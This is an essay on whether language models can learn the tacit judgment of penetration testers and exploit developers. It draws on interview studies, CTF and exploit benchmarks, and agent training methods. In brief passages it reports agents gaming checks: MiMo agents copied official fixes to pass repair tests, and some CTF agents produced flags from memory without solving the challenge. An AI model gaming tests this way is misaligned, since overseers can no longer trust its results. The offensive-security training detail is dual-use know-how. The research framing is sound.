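# Tacit knowledge in penetration testing and exploit development, and whether language models can learn it

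## Penetration testing, exploit development and how models learn them

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The system's owner commissions the test, and the tester uses the tools and techniques an attacker would use, then reports the weaknesses in writing. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the test to a visit to the doctor that finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. Unlike a doctor measuring blood pressure, however, a penetration tester often has no fixed procedure to follow.

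Experienced testers often report that they simply knew where to look, and many cannot explain how. This is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that shows in what a person does but that they have not put, or cannot put, into words. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, now do much of the same work. It is an open question whether they have acquired this tacit knowledge or do the work without it.

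### An engagement from first look to report

Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals for *Understanding Hackers' Work* and found that a typical penetration test occupies one or two people for five to ten days. Suppose, as an ordinary example, that a company that sells booking software to veterinary clinics hires a tester, Ines, for seven days. Before she starts, she and the company agree on rules of engagement, which Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. Ines will work on a copy of the system, with staff accounts at two fictitious clinics.

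She spends the first day mapping the application, using automated scanners to look for well-known faults and a checklist of what to test for. By evening she has a list of about two hundred pages and functions. She has time to examine perhaps thirty of them carefully, and no rule for choosing which. She begins with the function that moves an animal's records from one clinic to another, because its error messages are worded differently from those elsewhere and she suspects that somebody else wrote it later and in a hurry.

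On the second day, a stray punctuation mark in the search box produces an error. This is a lead, a suspected weakness that a tester may pursue or drop. The database may have read her input as a command, a filter may have caught it, or the page may have a bug that no one can exploit. She times the responses to find out which, but the timings vary too much to tell. After three hours she gives up on the search box. She may be wrong to do so, and her checklist has no rule for how long to spend on an ambiguous error.

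On the third day, Ines tests the transfer function. She requests a record that her clinic has no right to see and expects a refusal, but the page reports success and omits the animal's name. She infers that the program fetches the record first, then checks permission and blanks out only part of the result. She cannot see the code, so this is a guess, but she uses it to choose her next requests. By the fifth day she has found that the printable summary of a transfer skips the permission check altogether. Each weakness is minor alone, but together they let any clinic read every other clinic's files. According to the *penetration testing* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of this kind.

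With two days left, she could push deeper through the hole she has found or look at functions she has not yet opened. The rules of engagement permit both. She chooses the unopened functions, finds nothing, and writes her report. In it she describes the two weaknesses, the evidence, the severity and the repair. She leaves out the odd wording that sent her to the transfer function and the search box she abandoned. A trainee who learned from reports like this one would see all of her conclusions but almost none of the choices she made along the way.

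### What each activity starts from and what counts as success

Penetration testing is closely related to vulnerability research and exploit development. Vulnerability research is the search for unknown security flaws in software. Exploit development turns a known flaw into an exploit, a program that reliably gives an attacker some capability.

| Activity | Starts from | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|
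| Penetration test | One customer's system, an agreed scope and a fixed number of days | A report of weaknesses that the owner can act on |
| Vulnerability research | A piece of software, often widely used | A previously unknown flaw that others can confirm |
| Exploit development | A known flaw, usually with an input that triggers it | A program that reliably delivers a capability, such as running the attacker's own code |

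These kinds of work overlap. The weaknesses Ines found were previously unknown because nobody else runs that customer's software. But the working conditions differ a good deal. Happe and Cito contrast a tester who faces a different web application every week with James Kettle, a researcher who spent years on a single class of attack. The researcher can spend a month on one suspicion, and has more use for a deep knowledge of bug classes, the families of flaws that share an underlying mistake, such as using memory after the program has released it.

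*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) defines exploit development unusually precisely, through 898 tasks built on real flaws in ordinary applications, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each task supplies a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The flaw might let an attacker write a few bytes past the end of a buffer. From there, the model must work step by step towards running code with privileges that the attacker should not have. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that only such code could reach. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the model used the intended flaw rather than an easier one. With standard defences switched off and two hours per task, the two best models in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded on 157 and 120 tasks respectively.

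Much of the research on models uses capture the flag exercises (CTFs), in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. In a CTF, somebody has planted the weakness and knows it is there, which was not true of the veterinary software.

### Where bugs hide, which lead to drop, how targets behave

Ines made three kinds of choices without a rule to follow, and together they are what people usually mean by a hacker's intuition.

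Some of this tacit knowledge concerns where bugs are likely to be. A researcher studying a photo viewer that can open forty file formats might start with one that hardly anyone has used since the 1990s, because she expects its code to be old and few people to have reviewed it. She makes this choice before she has seen any flaw.

Knowing which leads to drop is a different skill, and it is less visible because it results in work not being done. Suppose the photo viewer crashes on a damaged file. The researcher has seen many similar crashes that stopped the program and did nothing worse, so after an hour she moves on, although she has not proved that this one is harmless.

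Testers also develop a feel for how targets behave. For example, a login page might reject an invented username at once but a real one after a slight pause. Without seeing the code, the tester infers that the program looks up the name first and runs its slow password check only for accounts that exist. She can then predict how the program will respond to inputs she has not tried.

All of this knowledge can be at least partly put into words. The advice to distrust old file formats fits in a sentence, and the testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed could name functions, such as file uploads, that they thought were hard to build safely. It is harder to explain how to weigh the evidence, such as how odd a message must look before it deserves attention ahead of an upload form, or how much noise in the timings is enough reason to give up on them.

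In all three, experts find some flaws by recognition, meaning that the flaw resembles one they have seen before, and derive others from how the code behaves. They often do both in the same hour. With a model, the two are hard to tell apart from outside, because its training text may describe the very flaw that it appears to work out.

### How a model can come by such knowledge

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop and reads their results. The record of its thoughts, commands, results and dead ends is called the trajectory. The harness is the code and instructions around the model that make it an agent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists at least three parts of a harness: a system prompt (the standing instructions), tools, and context management, which controls what stays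 in the model's view as the trajectory grows.

A model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection, which can include source code, public notices of vulnerabilities and write-ups, which are the accounts people publish after solving a challenge. The doubt about this route is that finished accounts resemble Ines's report. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which describes a method for turning write-ups into artificial trajectories, offers a small piece of evidence. It found that trajectories generated in a single pass were often too linear, without the trial and error common in human work. The write-ups may lack the dead ends, or the model that generated the trajectories may tend to leave them out.

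The second route is training on trajectories, which at least contain wrong turns. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, ran agents on 658 CTF challenges and kept only the 1,006 trajectories that ended with the flag. Limiting these by length and to two per challenge left 486, which they trained other models to imitate. This training data includes dead ends, but only within successful runs, and it has no cases where the sensible decision was to abandon the target.

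To get more successes, Zhuo and colleagues gave the agents public write-ups as hints where they could find a match. They then removed the write-ups from the trajectories before training so that the trained model would not learn to copy hints. This also causes a subtler loss, because where a hint had steered the agent, the trajectory contains the right choice but not what prompted it.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task instead of imitating examples. An automatic test, called a checker, scores each attempt by whether it succeeded, for example by causing a crash or capturing a secret. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In principle, this could teach a model judgment that no one has written down, much as practice teaches a person. What the model learns depends heavily on what the checker accepts. *MiMo-V2.6* describes security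 training in which the agent must build an input that triggers one particular known flaw. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the agent triggered the right flaw. The checker therefore accepts an attempt only if both the type of memory error and the function where the crash occurs match the original bug report.

That is a careful design, but the task description gives the agent the type of flaw and the function that must crash, so the agent gets no practice in judging where bugs hide, which an expert has to do. It does get practice in working out how targets behave, since it receives the compiled program and can run it under a debugger.

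Dropping a lead is harder to reward. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains agents to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, sets its rewards so that any success outscores any failure, with a deduction of at most 0.1 for cost and 0.05 for malformed tool calls. The researchers also wanted to reward good intermediate steps, but had no reliable way to check them across different families of flaw. A decision to drop a lead therefore earns credit only if the whole attempt later succeeds, whether or not the decision was sound. Training can also reinforce the wrong behavior. On ordinary software repair tasks, MiMo agents sometimes downloaded a newer release of the program and copied the official fix, which passed the tests.

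The remaining route leaves the model as it is and supplies the knowledge at run time, through the harness or a playbook (written guidance that the agent reads while it works). The write-ups that Zhuo and colleagues gave their agents raised success rates by up to 64% in relative terms, but a write-up of the same challenge, even with the flag blacked out, is much closer to an answer than general advice would be. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time lost sight of earlier discoveries and fixated on whatever they had done last. Its harness added a tree of tasks that kept every open lead in view, and agents completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 did alone. Those models are long obsolete, but the tree shows that a harness can take over some of the bookkeeping involved in choosing leads. A playbook can spread expertise, but only expertise that somebody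 has already put into words, which by definition is no longer tacit.

A single agent may draw on all of these at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards where a given choice came from.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To ask whether models can learn what expert hackers know is to ask at least three things.

An agent can match an expert's results, finding what the expert finds on the same targets and within the same limits, without having the expert's judgment. Judgment means choosing well at the points where Ines had no rule, on targets unlike those the agent trained on, and revising the choice when the evidence changes. Ines, for example, would have gone back to the search box if its timings had settled down. An agent that can examine all two hundred functions doesn't need to know which thirty matter, and one that can run a separate copy for each lead doesn't need to drop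 any. For the software's owner, this may be just as good. But it depends on attempts being inexpensive and on something that reports success, such as the flag in a practice target, which the veterinary system didn't have.

Scores alone are evidence only for or against the claim about results, and even there they need care. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,056 flags that six models had recovered in CTF exercises. Of these, 72.9% came from an attack the agent had actually carried out. In another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers accepted, and the remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In one of those unsupported runs, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, remarked that the challenge was well known, and produced the correct flag anyway. Such recall was rare,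 since recall and outside look-up together account for 17 cases, compared with 151 in which the exercise had left the flag exposed. Milner and colleagues point out that the same problem affects training, because researchers who select trajectories by their flags do not examine how the agent obtained them.

The 72.9% does not establish judgment either. An executed attack shows that the agent can carry one out, but the agent might have found it with a shrewd first guess or only after trying everything else. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what the agent opened first, what it abandoned and when, and what it did after an ambiguous answer. Failures can also mislead, because Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost three dollars. An agent that had picked the right lead but reached that limit would count as having failed.

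## What interviews and observation show about expert hackers

A tester's report leaves out most of her choices, so to study them, researchers have to interview her or watch her work. Most have used interviews. They borrowed their theory and interview technique from psychologists who studied firefighters, soldiers and other people who make quick decisions in dangerous places.

### Recognition-primed decisions

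In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein began studying decision-making under pressure by interviewing a fire chief, who warned him that the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions and only followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* tells this story and explains the model that Klein's team later developed. The company trains people to make such decisions, so it has an interest in the model's success.

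In the model, an experienced person who meets a new situation matches it to a familiar type, usually without recalling any particular earlier case. From the match, she knows which cues deserve attention, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people normally do in such situations. If events go against her expectations, she reassesses the situation and gathers more information. Otherwise, she imagines the result of the usual action, and either goes ahead, adjusts it or moves on to the next action she can think of. She considers options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough.

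Ines's third day fits this fairly well. She expected the transfer function to reject her request, and when it didn't, she looked for an explanation.

Klein's team defined a decision as a moment when a novice could have acted differently from the expert, so that the count did not depend on the firefighters noticing that they had decided anything. The team identified 134 decisions and judged that the firefighters had made 117 of them, or 87%, by recognition. The firefighters made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

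Most of the other 17 decisions came from a single case that lasted several days, in which the firefighters lacked relevant experience and called in outside consultants. ShadowBox Training treats that case as untypical and not very relevant to training, but it may be the most relevant one for hacking. A penetration test also lasts for days, the software is often new to the tester, and she has time to read the documentation or ask the customer. So there is little reason to expect the 87% figure to apply to her work, even if she makes many of her smaller choices the way Klein described.

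### The Critical Decision Method and fifteen experts

The Critical Decision Method is an interview technique for uncovering choices of this kind. The interviewer goes over one real incident several times, asking on each pass about something the previous one left out. Andrew Wilson used the method in doctoral research that he summarised on the blog of Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws). Plushcap's *Bugcrowd Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates the summary to 22 June 2026 and lists Wilson as vice-president for offensive AI.

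Wilson interviewed 15 recognised experts who were bug bounty hunters, CTF competitors or security consultants. Each chose one engagement to talk about, and he took them through it four times.

On the first pass they built a timeline. On the second they added the circumstances, such as how far into the job they were and whether they were short of time or had hit dead ends. On the third, Wilson asked what had caught their attention, what in their surroundings had influenced them, and which past experiences had shaped their decisions. On the last pass he asked about alternatives, such as where a less experienced person would have got stuck, and why. In an interview like this, Ines would probably mention the oddly worded error messages by the third pass.

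Twelve of the 15 participants never mentioned methodology (the published guides and checklists for assessing a target) as a factor in their decisions. They cited past experience instead. A former software engineer recognised a class of flaw from having once written code with the same mistake. A CTF player took apart a login process the way he had taken apart a similar challenge in a competition. A consultant concentrated on one area because earlier clients with the same vendor's products had had similar problems there. The other three described methodology as a way to organise and report their work, and said it had helped them learn.

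This count is weaker evidence against methodology than it seems. In the third pass, the interviewer asks directly about past experience, but nothing in the Bugcrowd post indicates that the interviewer asked about checklists in any pass, and people tend to talk about what they are asked. Since 2012, Wilson had also been hearing hackers say that they "kind of knew where to look", and he designed the study because the recognition model already seemed to describe them. People also seem to be bad at telling whether they are following a procedure. An expert who worked through a checklist for years may no longer notice that she is following one, while Klein's fire chief made the opposite mistake and reported following a protocol that he could not produce.

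Wilson announced that he would present the full findings at a conference in Virginia on 24 June. ShadowBox Training's *Save the Date* (2025) identifies it as the 18th International Conference on Naturalistic Decision Making. In the blog post, which is only about a thousand words long, Wilson does not explain how he chose the experts, how he coded their answers or whether anyone else checked the count.

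Happe and Cito found something different in their twelve interviews, which lasted 55 minutes on average. Their testers had at least four years in security and an average of nine years' work experience. All were men, and most worked in Central Europe. The researchers found the first few through security companies, conferences and competition finals, then asked each one to recommend others. Every tester who described web application work combined exploratory testing, which they said was guided by intuition, with exhaustive testing that followed a checklist or standard. Two of the twelve called penetration tests "catalog-based".

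The two studies are probably compatible. Wilson asked about one notable engagement, while Happe and Cito asked about ordinary jobs, including the routine parts. A paying customer also expects the tester to cover the whole system, which bounty hunters and CTF competitors don't have to do. Several testers said they used checklists, automated scans or a colleague's opinion to control the quality of their work, because they didn't want to be responsible for missing a flaw that an attacker later used. On this reading, checklists mainly help experts avoid missing ordinary flaws and contribute little to finding the ones they are proud of.

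### Where bugs hide

The testers Happe and Cito interviewed said their intuition came from earlier penetration tests, CTFs, previous work for the same client or industry, and their own years as programmers. One said he looks for the errors he used to make in C and C++. The former engineer in Wilson's study gave much the same account, and because the two studies recruited separately, the agreement is some evidence that the account is accurate.

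Some of these hunches had started with reading. Testers reported that a vulnerability they had recently read about would catch their eye during a job and prompt further research. One kept a map of topics from his everyday reading and consulted it during assignments. They also considered solving a CTF challenge, or just reading a write-up of one, an efficient way to learn about a single type of flaw, although specialists in industrial systems found CTFs shallow. Part of what testers call intuition therefore begins as text, which is of some interest for language models. But all of these testers also had years of practice, so we cannot tell from the interviews how much they would have learned from reading alone.

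For his doctoral dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Votipka interviewed both experts and non-experts about how they look for vulnerabilities, a comparison that neither interview study attempted. He used cognitive task analysis, the family of techniques that includes the Critical Decision Method. The two groups followed the same process but differed in the variety of security experience that informed their searches. If that is right, beginners who can't find bugs usually lack varied experience rather than a step in the process, and teaching them the steps more thoroughly will not help much.

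Votipka also studied developers who write flawed code, which gives some idea why varied experience would be useful to hackers. He sorted the vulnerabilities in entries to a secure programming competition into protections that the developers never implemented, misunderstandings, and mistakes. Developers struggled with complex security concepts and did not recognise how small design decisions could lead to vulnerabilities. A misunderstanding that many programmers share will turn up in many programs, so a hacker who has seen it once has a reasonable chance of recognising it elsewhere.

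Such knowledge also goes out of date. Several of the testers in Happe and Cito complained that injection flaws, common ten years earlier, had become rare because modern web frameworks prevent them by default. They found themselves looking more for flaws in business logic, the rules specific to one application, such as which clinic may transfer which animal. A tester who learned where to look for bugs on older software could be right less often without feeling any less confident.

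ShadowBox Training notes that the recognition model relies on what psychologists call availability, the ease with which similar past experiences come to mind. Some psychologists study availability as a source of error, because what comes to mind easily isn't necessarily likely. A tester who looks for a flaw she read about last week may have good reason to expect it, or she may be looking for it only because she remembers it.

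Carreira, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions*, looked for availability bias in 525,771 answers submitted by 26,716 users of picoCTF, a large educational hacking platform. The answers covered 378 challenges between 2020 and 2024. The researchers counted an answer as a sign of this bias if it had the right content but lacked the standard wrapper that the platform requires around every flag. They found at least one such answer in 165 challenges, but in the median challenge these made up only 0.63% of the wrong answers. Carelessness would explain them equally well, as they partly concede. The error also occurs after the player has solved the problem, so it has little bearing on how people choose where to look.

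A larger worry is that this part of intuition can appear to work when it does not. Happe and Cito warn that testers may find flaws in the areas they concentrate on while missing many in areas they habitually ignore. Finding one flaw also draws attention to an area, and the extra attention often turns up more flaws there.

Suppose 40 of the 200 functions in the veterinary software had flaws, scattered at random, and Ines found every flaw in the functions she examined. If she picked the 30 functions that seemed most suspicious to her, she would find flaws in about six, and each would seem to confirm her instinct. She would also find flaws in about six if the 30 functions were chosen at random. To test whether her instinct does better than chance, someone would have to examine a random sample as well as her choices, and none of these interview studies did that.

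### How a target behaves

Happe and Cito found that all of their testers studied the requests they sent and checked the responses for error messages and anything unexpected. The testers' expectations came from mental models of how the software should behave. They built these models on earlier jobs and revised them as they learned about the application they were testing.

The content of such a model depends on the work. A web tester works out which users should be able to see which data. If the customer provides no documentation, she approximates the rules by experimenting and comparing the application with similar ones. Testing these permissions took more time than anything else in web assignments, and the testers had few tools for it. Red teams, which imitate a real attacker pursuing a specific objective for a month or more, try to learn how the whole company works. They keep a map of the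 parts they have reached and compare it with an imagined map of the rest, which includes their objective.

The testers could explain this part of their knowledge better than the rest, describing what they had modelled and what they used it for. They were vaguer about the moment when something seems wrong. One interviewee, who apologised for sounding esoteric, suspected "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". The testers also checked their models. When a tool reported what kind of system they were facing, they made sure the answer was plausible, and they sometimes confirmed the database type with the client before narrowing their tests to it.

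Mental models make it harder to accept Wilson's summary of expert hacking as recognition. Ines recognised a situation, in Klein's sense, when she noticed that a page had not refused her, but she had not recognised a flaw. She guessed the order of the program's checks from its behaviour, not from any earlier bug. An interviewer who asked only what had first caught her attention would record the moment of recognition and miss the several hours of deduction that took her from there to the printable summary.

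Votipka studied this kind of deduction in observational interviews with experts in reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a program does without its source code. In his model, the experts first get an overview of the program, then scan its components, and finally run focused experiments. He analysed the sessions for the experts' questions and hypotheses, how they tested them, and what they decided as a result. He also looked for beacons, recognisable features that hint at what a piece of code is for.

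Suppose an expert is examining the program inside an electronic door lock. She notices a long table of numbers that she knows from a common encryption method. The table is a beacon, and recognizing it lets her guess within a second or two that the code around it checks software updates. She still has to test the guess, which she can do by reading further or by running the program with a slightly altered update to see whether the program rejects it.

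### When to drop a lead

Experts have said much less about giving up. Most of the evidence in Happe and Cito concerns limits that testers accept before a job begins. One tester said that nobody looks for unknown flaws during an internal network test, where known weaknesses and misconfigurations are the usual way in. Another had moved away from fuzzing, which means sending a program many malformed inputs, because it took too much time and computing power. Specialists in industrial systems often had to stop analyzing an unfamiliar protocol when they ran out of time.

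These are sensible decisions, but they don't require much feel for an individual lead. Some of the quitting may not reflect judgment at all. The testers disliked repetitive work and tests whose results seemed predictable, and at least one admitted that on web applications his motivation fell after three or four days. If he dropped a lead on the fifth day, he might not know whether the lead was poor or he was just bored.

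Carreira and colleagues used the picoCTF records to study persistence on a much larger scale. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between players and between challenges, each wrong answer was associated with a drop of almost half in the odds of success. The model gives a typical player a 76.5% chance of success before any wrong answer, and its formula implies a chance of about 34% after three wrong answers and 13% after five. Players often kept trying anyway. The median was three wrong answers per player per challenge, and some players gave more than twenty.

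Carreira and colleagues interpret this as a sign of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already put into it, but their data don't establish that. A one-in-three chance may be well worth another try, especially for a student who has come to the site to practise. Showing that players persist for too long would require knowing how much time and effort another attempt takes and what else they might do with the time. This can't be determined from the records, which contain no starting times. The researchers acknowledge that players may also try again because they have made progress.

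The result is also hard to apply to leads, because the platform records only submissions. A player may pursue six ideas, abandon five and submit an answer based on the sixth, and the five decisions to quit, which are the ones of interest here, go unrecorded. Every CTF challenge also has a solution, which gives players a good reason to keep trying that Ines lacked.

The study implies that nobody should assume hackers quit at the right time. Its players were mostly students and other learners, so it cannot show that experts quit badly. But Carreira and colleagues also cite analyses of transcripts from red-team exercises, which reported sunk-cost effects and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Those studies were small, and their analysts applied the labels after the event, but their subjects were much closer to Ines than a student on picoCTF is,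 and the findings also give reason to doubt that testers quit well. The main evidence against this is the testers' own impression that they use their time well.

No one has measured how long experts pursue a lead before dropping it. If an agent spends three hours on a hopeless search box, we don't know whether an expert would have moved on after twenty minutes.

### How far to trust the experts' accounts

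An expert who describes an old engagement knows how it ended. Ines knows that the transfer function was flawed, so the odd wording of its error messages now looks like a clue. She may have noticed ten other oddities that week which led nowhere, and she has less reason to remember them. The Critical Decision Method offers some protection against hindsight, because the interviewer establishes the order of events before asking for reasons. But Ines still knows the result when she gives her reasons, so she can sincerely give an explanation that is plausible and wrong, as language models also do when they describe their own methods.

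Wilson's results contain a hint of this. Klein's firefighters typically matched a situation to a general type rather than recalling a specific one, but the experts in the Bugcrowd post named specific sources, such as a competition challenge or a former client's software. Hackers may recall individual cases more often because each bug is distinctive. Or, when an interviewer asked which past experience had shaped a decision, they may have searched their memories and found one that fitted. The published summary gives no way to choose between these explanations.

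The interviews also probably overrepresent knowledge that experts can easily put into words, and they will miss any that is truly tacit. An expert can easily say "I had seen that vendor's products fail before," but will find it harder to explain why they trusted or ignored a noisy timing measurement. So recognition of past cases may make up a larger share of the interviews than of the work.

Letting experts choose which engagements to discuss adds to the problem, because few people would choose one in which a strong hunch produced nothing. Fifteen engagements chosen this way can show that past experience sometimes leads to a flaw, but not how often it leads to nothing. Without knowing how often experts' hunches fail, one can't say whether a hunch is worth following or compare their success rate with that of an agent's guesses.

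The participants were also chosen for their success. Wilson wanted recognised experts, and Happe and Cito began partly with competition finalists. Many testers with equally varied backgrounds and strong hunches may have found little and never become known. If so, the qualities that successful hackers share need not be the ones that made them successful. Votipka's non-experts provide a useful comparison, but comparing two existing groups does not prove that experience caused the difference, because people with a talent for the work may stay in it longer and gain more experience.

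The testers disagreed about talent. One told Happe and Cito that nobody is born a super hacker, while another claimed that the best testers he knew had already behaved like hackers in kindergarten. They agreed that practice improves the skill. These opinions and recollections cannot settle whether intuition can be learned.

Another complication is that some practitioners know the theory. In *Recognition Primed Bug Bounty Hunting*, a talk for other bug hunters, Elsmore uses a decision-making model and his experience in the emergency services to explain the decisions behind his own high-paying finds. He is also a retained firefighter in New South Wales, so he is unusually well placed to compare the two jobs. His account suggests that the model is useful to someone who does both, but it is not independent support for the model, because he used it to organise his memories. Anyone who has heard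 such a talk may do the same in a later interview.

Larger samples would not fix most of this. Happe and Cito stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes, which is a normal rule for this kind of research. This indicates that they had heard most of what that community would tell them, but not whether the community is right about itself, particularly when members recommend one another and read many of the same sources.

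A better check would be to have testers write down how likely they think each part of a system is to contain a flaw before they open it, and then have someone else examine every part, including the ones the testers skipped. This would measure the accuracy of their hunches without the influence of hindsight. Such intuition should be reliable only where people get regular feedback on their guesses, and testers normally get none on the functions they never open.

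## Why expertise goes unwritten, and whether text can carry it

Ines's report on the veterinary software left out much of what she knew by the end of the week. She could not have explained why one error message looked odder to her than another, and she saw no point in describing the search box she had given up on. She kept to herself a trick for getting past a common kind of filter, because it gives her an advantage over other testers. She also left out what she had learned about how this company's programmers tend to work, because it would be of no use on anyone else's software.

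Hackers' knowledge can be missing from print because it is hard to put into words, because nobody records the failed attempts, because someone keeps it secret for money or safety, or because it applies to only one target. A language model can learn by reading text, by imitating trajectories, by reinforcement learning, or from guidance at run time. The reason the knowledge is missing determines which of these methods could recover it.

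### Knowledge that resists words

The best-known account of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that he could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. He put the point more generally in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's explanation is that people can describe what they attend to, but are uncertain or ignorant of what they merely rely on. When Ines reads a page's response, she attends to what the program is doing, and relies on the wording, the delay and the layout to work that out. In Polanyi's account, if she turned her whole attention to one of those details, it would lose the meaning it had as part of the whole. So she can describe how she thinks the program works, but perhaps not which details convinced her.

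An interviewer may be able to identify what experts know but cannot explain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents, using the same family of interview techniques that Wilson later used on hackers. The interviews revealed a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and another colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and built a training course on them. If interviewers did the same with hackers, they would produce a playbook that an agent could read at run time.

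It may also be possible to copy an expert's choices without putting them into words. Kahneman and Klein report a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from eleven personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a simple statistical model that predicted the clinician's judgments from the same scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighted the scores more consistently.

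If this carries over to hacking, a model trained on an expert's trajectories might choose leads better than the expert does. But Goldberg knew which eleven numbers the clinicians were looking at. A recording of Ines's week would contain thousands of on-screen details but nothing about the earlier jobs that made some of them stand out. Such recordings also seem to be rare, and the trajectories Zhuo and colleagues trained on came from other agents.

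Text can carry some knowledge that no sentence in it states. Most English sentences follow grammar rules that their writers couldn't put into words, and language models learn those rules from the sentences. Similarly, public code contains many flaws along with their later fixes, so a model trained on enough of it could plausibly learn what flawed code tends to look like, even where no programmer has described it. But the model would learn only from flaws that somebody had found, so it might also pick up the habits of the people who looked for them.

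### Where hacking falls among Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needed to be. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules for using a language.

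In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins explains that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realize that a learner needs to be told something. He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee a way to do so for collective knowledge. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who knows. Collins had seen this among scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. Much of what they could pick up only from one another turned out to be relational.

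By this classification, a large part of what hackers leave unsaid is relational. Ines could have described the filter trick, the abandoned search box and the programmers' habits if she had wanted to or thought of it. Little of her work is bodily in the way cycling is. The sense that a response looks wrong is harder to classify. It may be somatic, since it depends on a trained brain, and the nurses' experience suggests such perceptions can sometimes be explained.

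Some of the work depends on collective judgment. Whether a page that reveals the name of an animal's vet is a flaw depends on what clinics and pet owners regard as private, which can't be determined from the code. Collins makes a similar point about baking. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but the society that eats the bread decides how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

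Language is the standard example of collective knowledge, and models now use it fluently after training mostly on text, although Collins's account might suggest that they would fail at this part. Collins could accept that they are fluent and still deny that they know anything. He grants that machines can do things, but he thinks we should not say they have knowledge, because they do not share our social and intentional life. That dispute is about the word "knowledge", and it leaves open how well a model can judge what a clinic would want kept private. Someone could test this by comparing the model's judgments with those of clinic staff.

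### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" in a different sense, which does apply to machines. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

Davies wanted something between two extremes. A program with a database of rules that it looks up has explicit knowledge of them. A program whose behaviour merely matches a rule might work in any number of ways inside. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when some internal structure corresponding to the rule actually produces the behaviour, although an observer can't simply read the rule off. He set three constraints:

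- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a meaning must produce their outputs through a shared internal mechanism. A network that has memorised every sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately does not qualify, even if all its answers are correct.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must have some property in common that makes the system send them to the shared mechanism. Here "syntactic" refers to the physical form of the input inside the system and has nothing to do with grammar.

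Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third constraint, because a network represents a word slightly differently in each context. The patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" need not share any part. Budding replies that a shared part isn't necessary. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to guide related inputs into the same processing.

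Budding's evidence for the second constraint is an experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited a small part of the network so that it completed prompts as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The edit mostly carried over to reworded prompts about the tower and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as expected if the prompts shared a mechanism. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Neither result was perfect, and other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not have located the shared mechanism.

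Her weaker constraint may also be harder to satisfy in security than in geography. A model needs to treat a flawed program and its repaired version differently, even though the two can differ by a single line. Later stages of processing may well separate such similar inputs, but that is not guaranteed.

Even if Budding is right, she has not shown that models have tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Polanyi meant what a person knows but can't tell, whereas Davies's constraints concern how a system works inside, whether or not it can express the knowledge. GPT-J could have tacit knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location by Davies's definition, even though it readily outputs the location when prompted.

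Davies's sense of tacit knowledge is still useful for asking whether a model has learned a bug class or memorised many separate bugs. A test like Meng's would alter whatever the model uses to spot a missing permission check. If the model has learned the class, its verdicts should change on many differently written programs that lack the check and stay the same on other flaws. But a model could pass this test and still be unable to choose which of two hundred functions to open first.

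### Failures that nobody records

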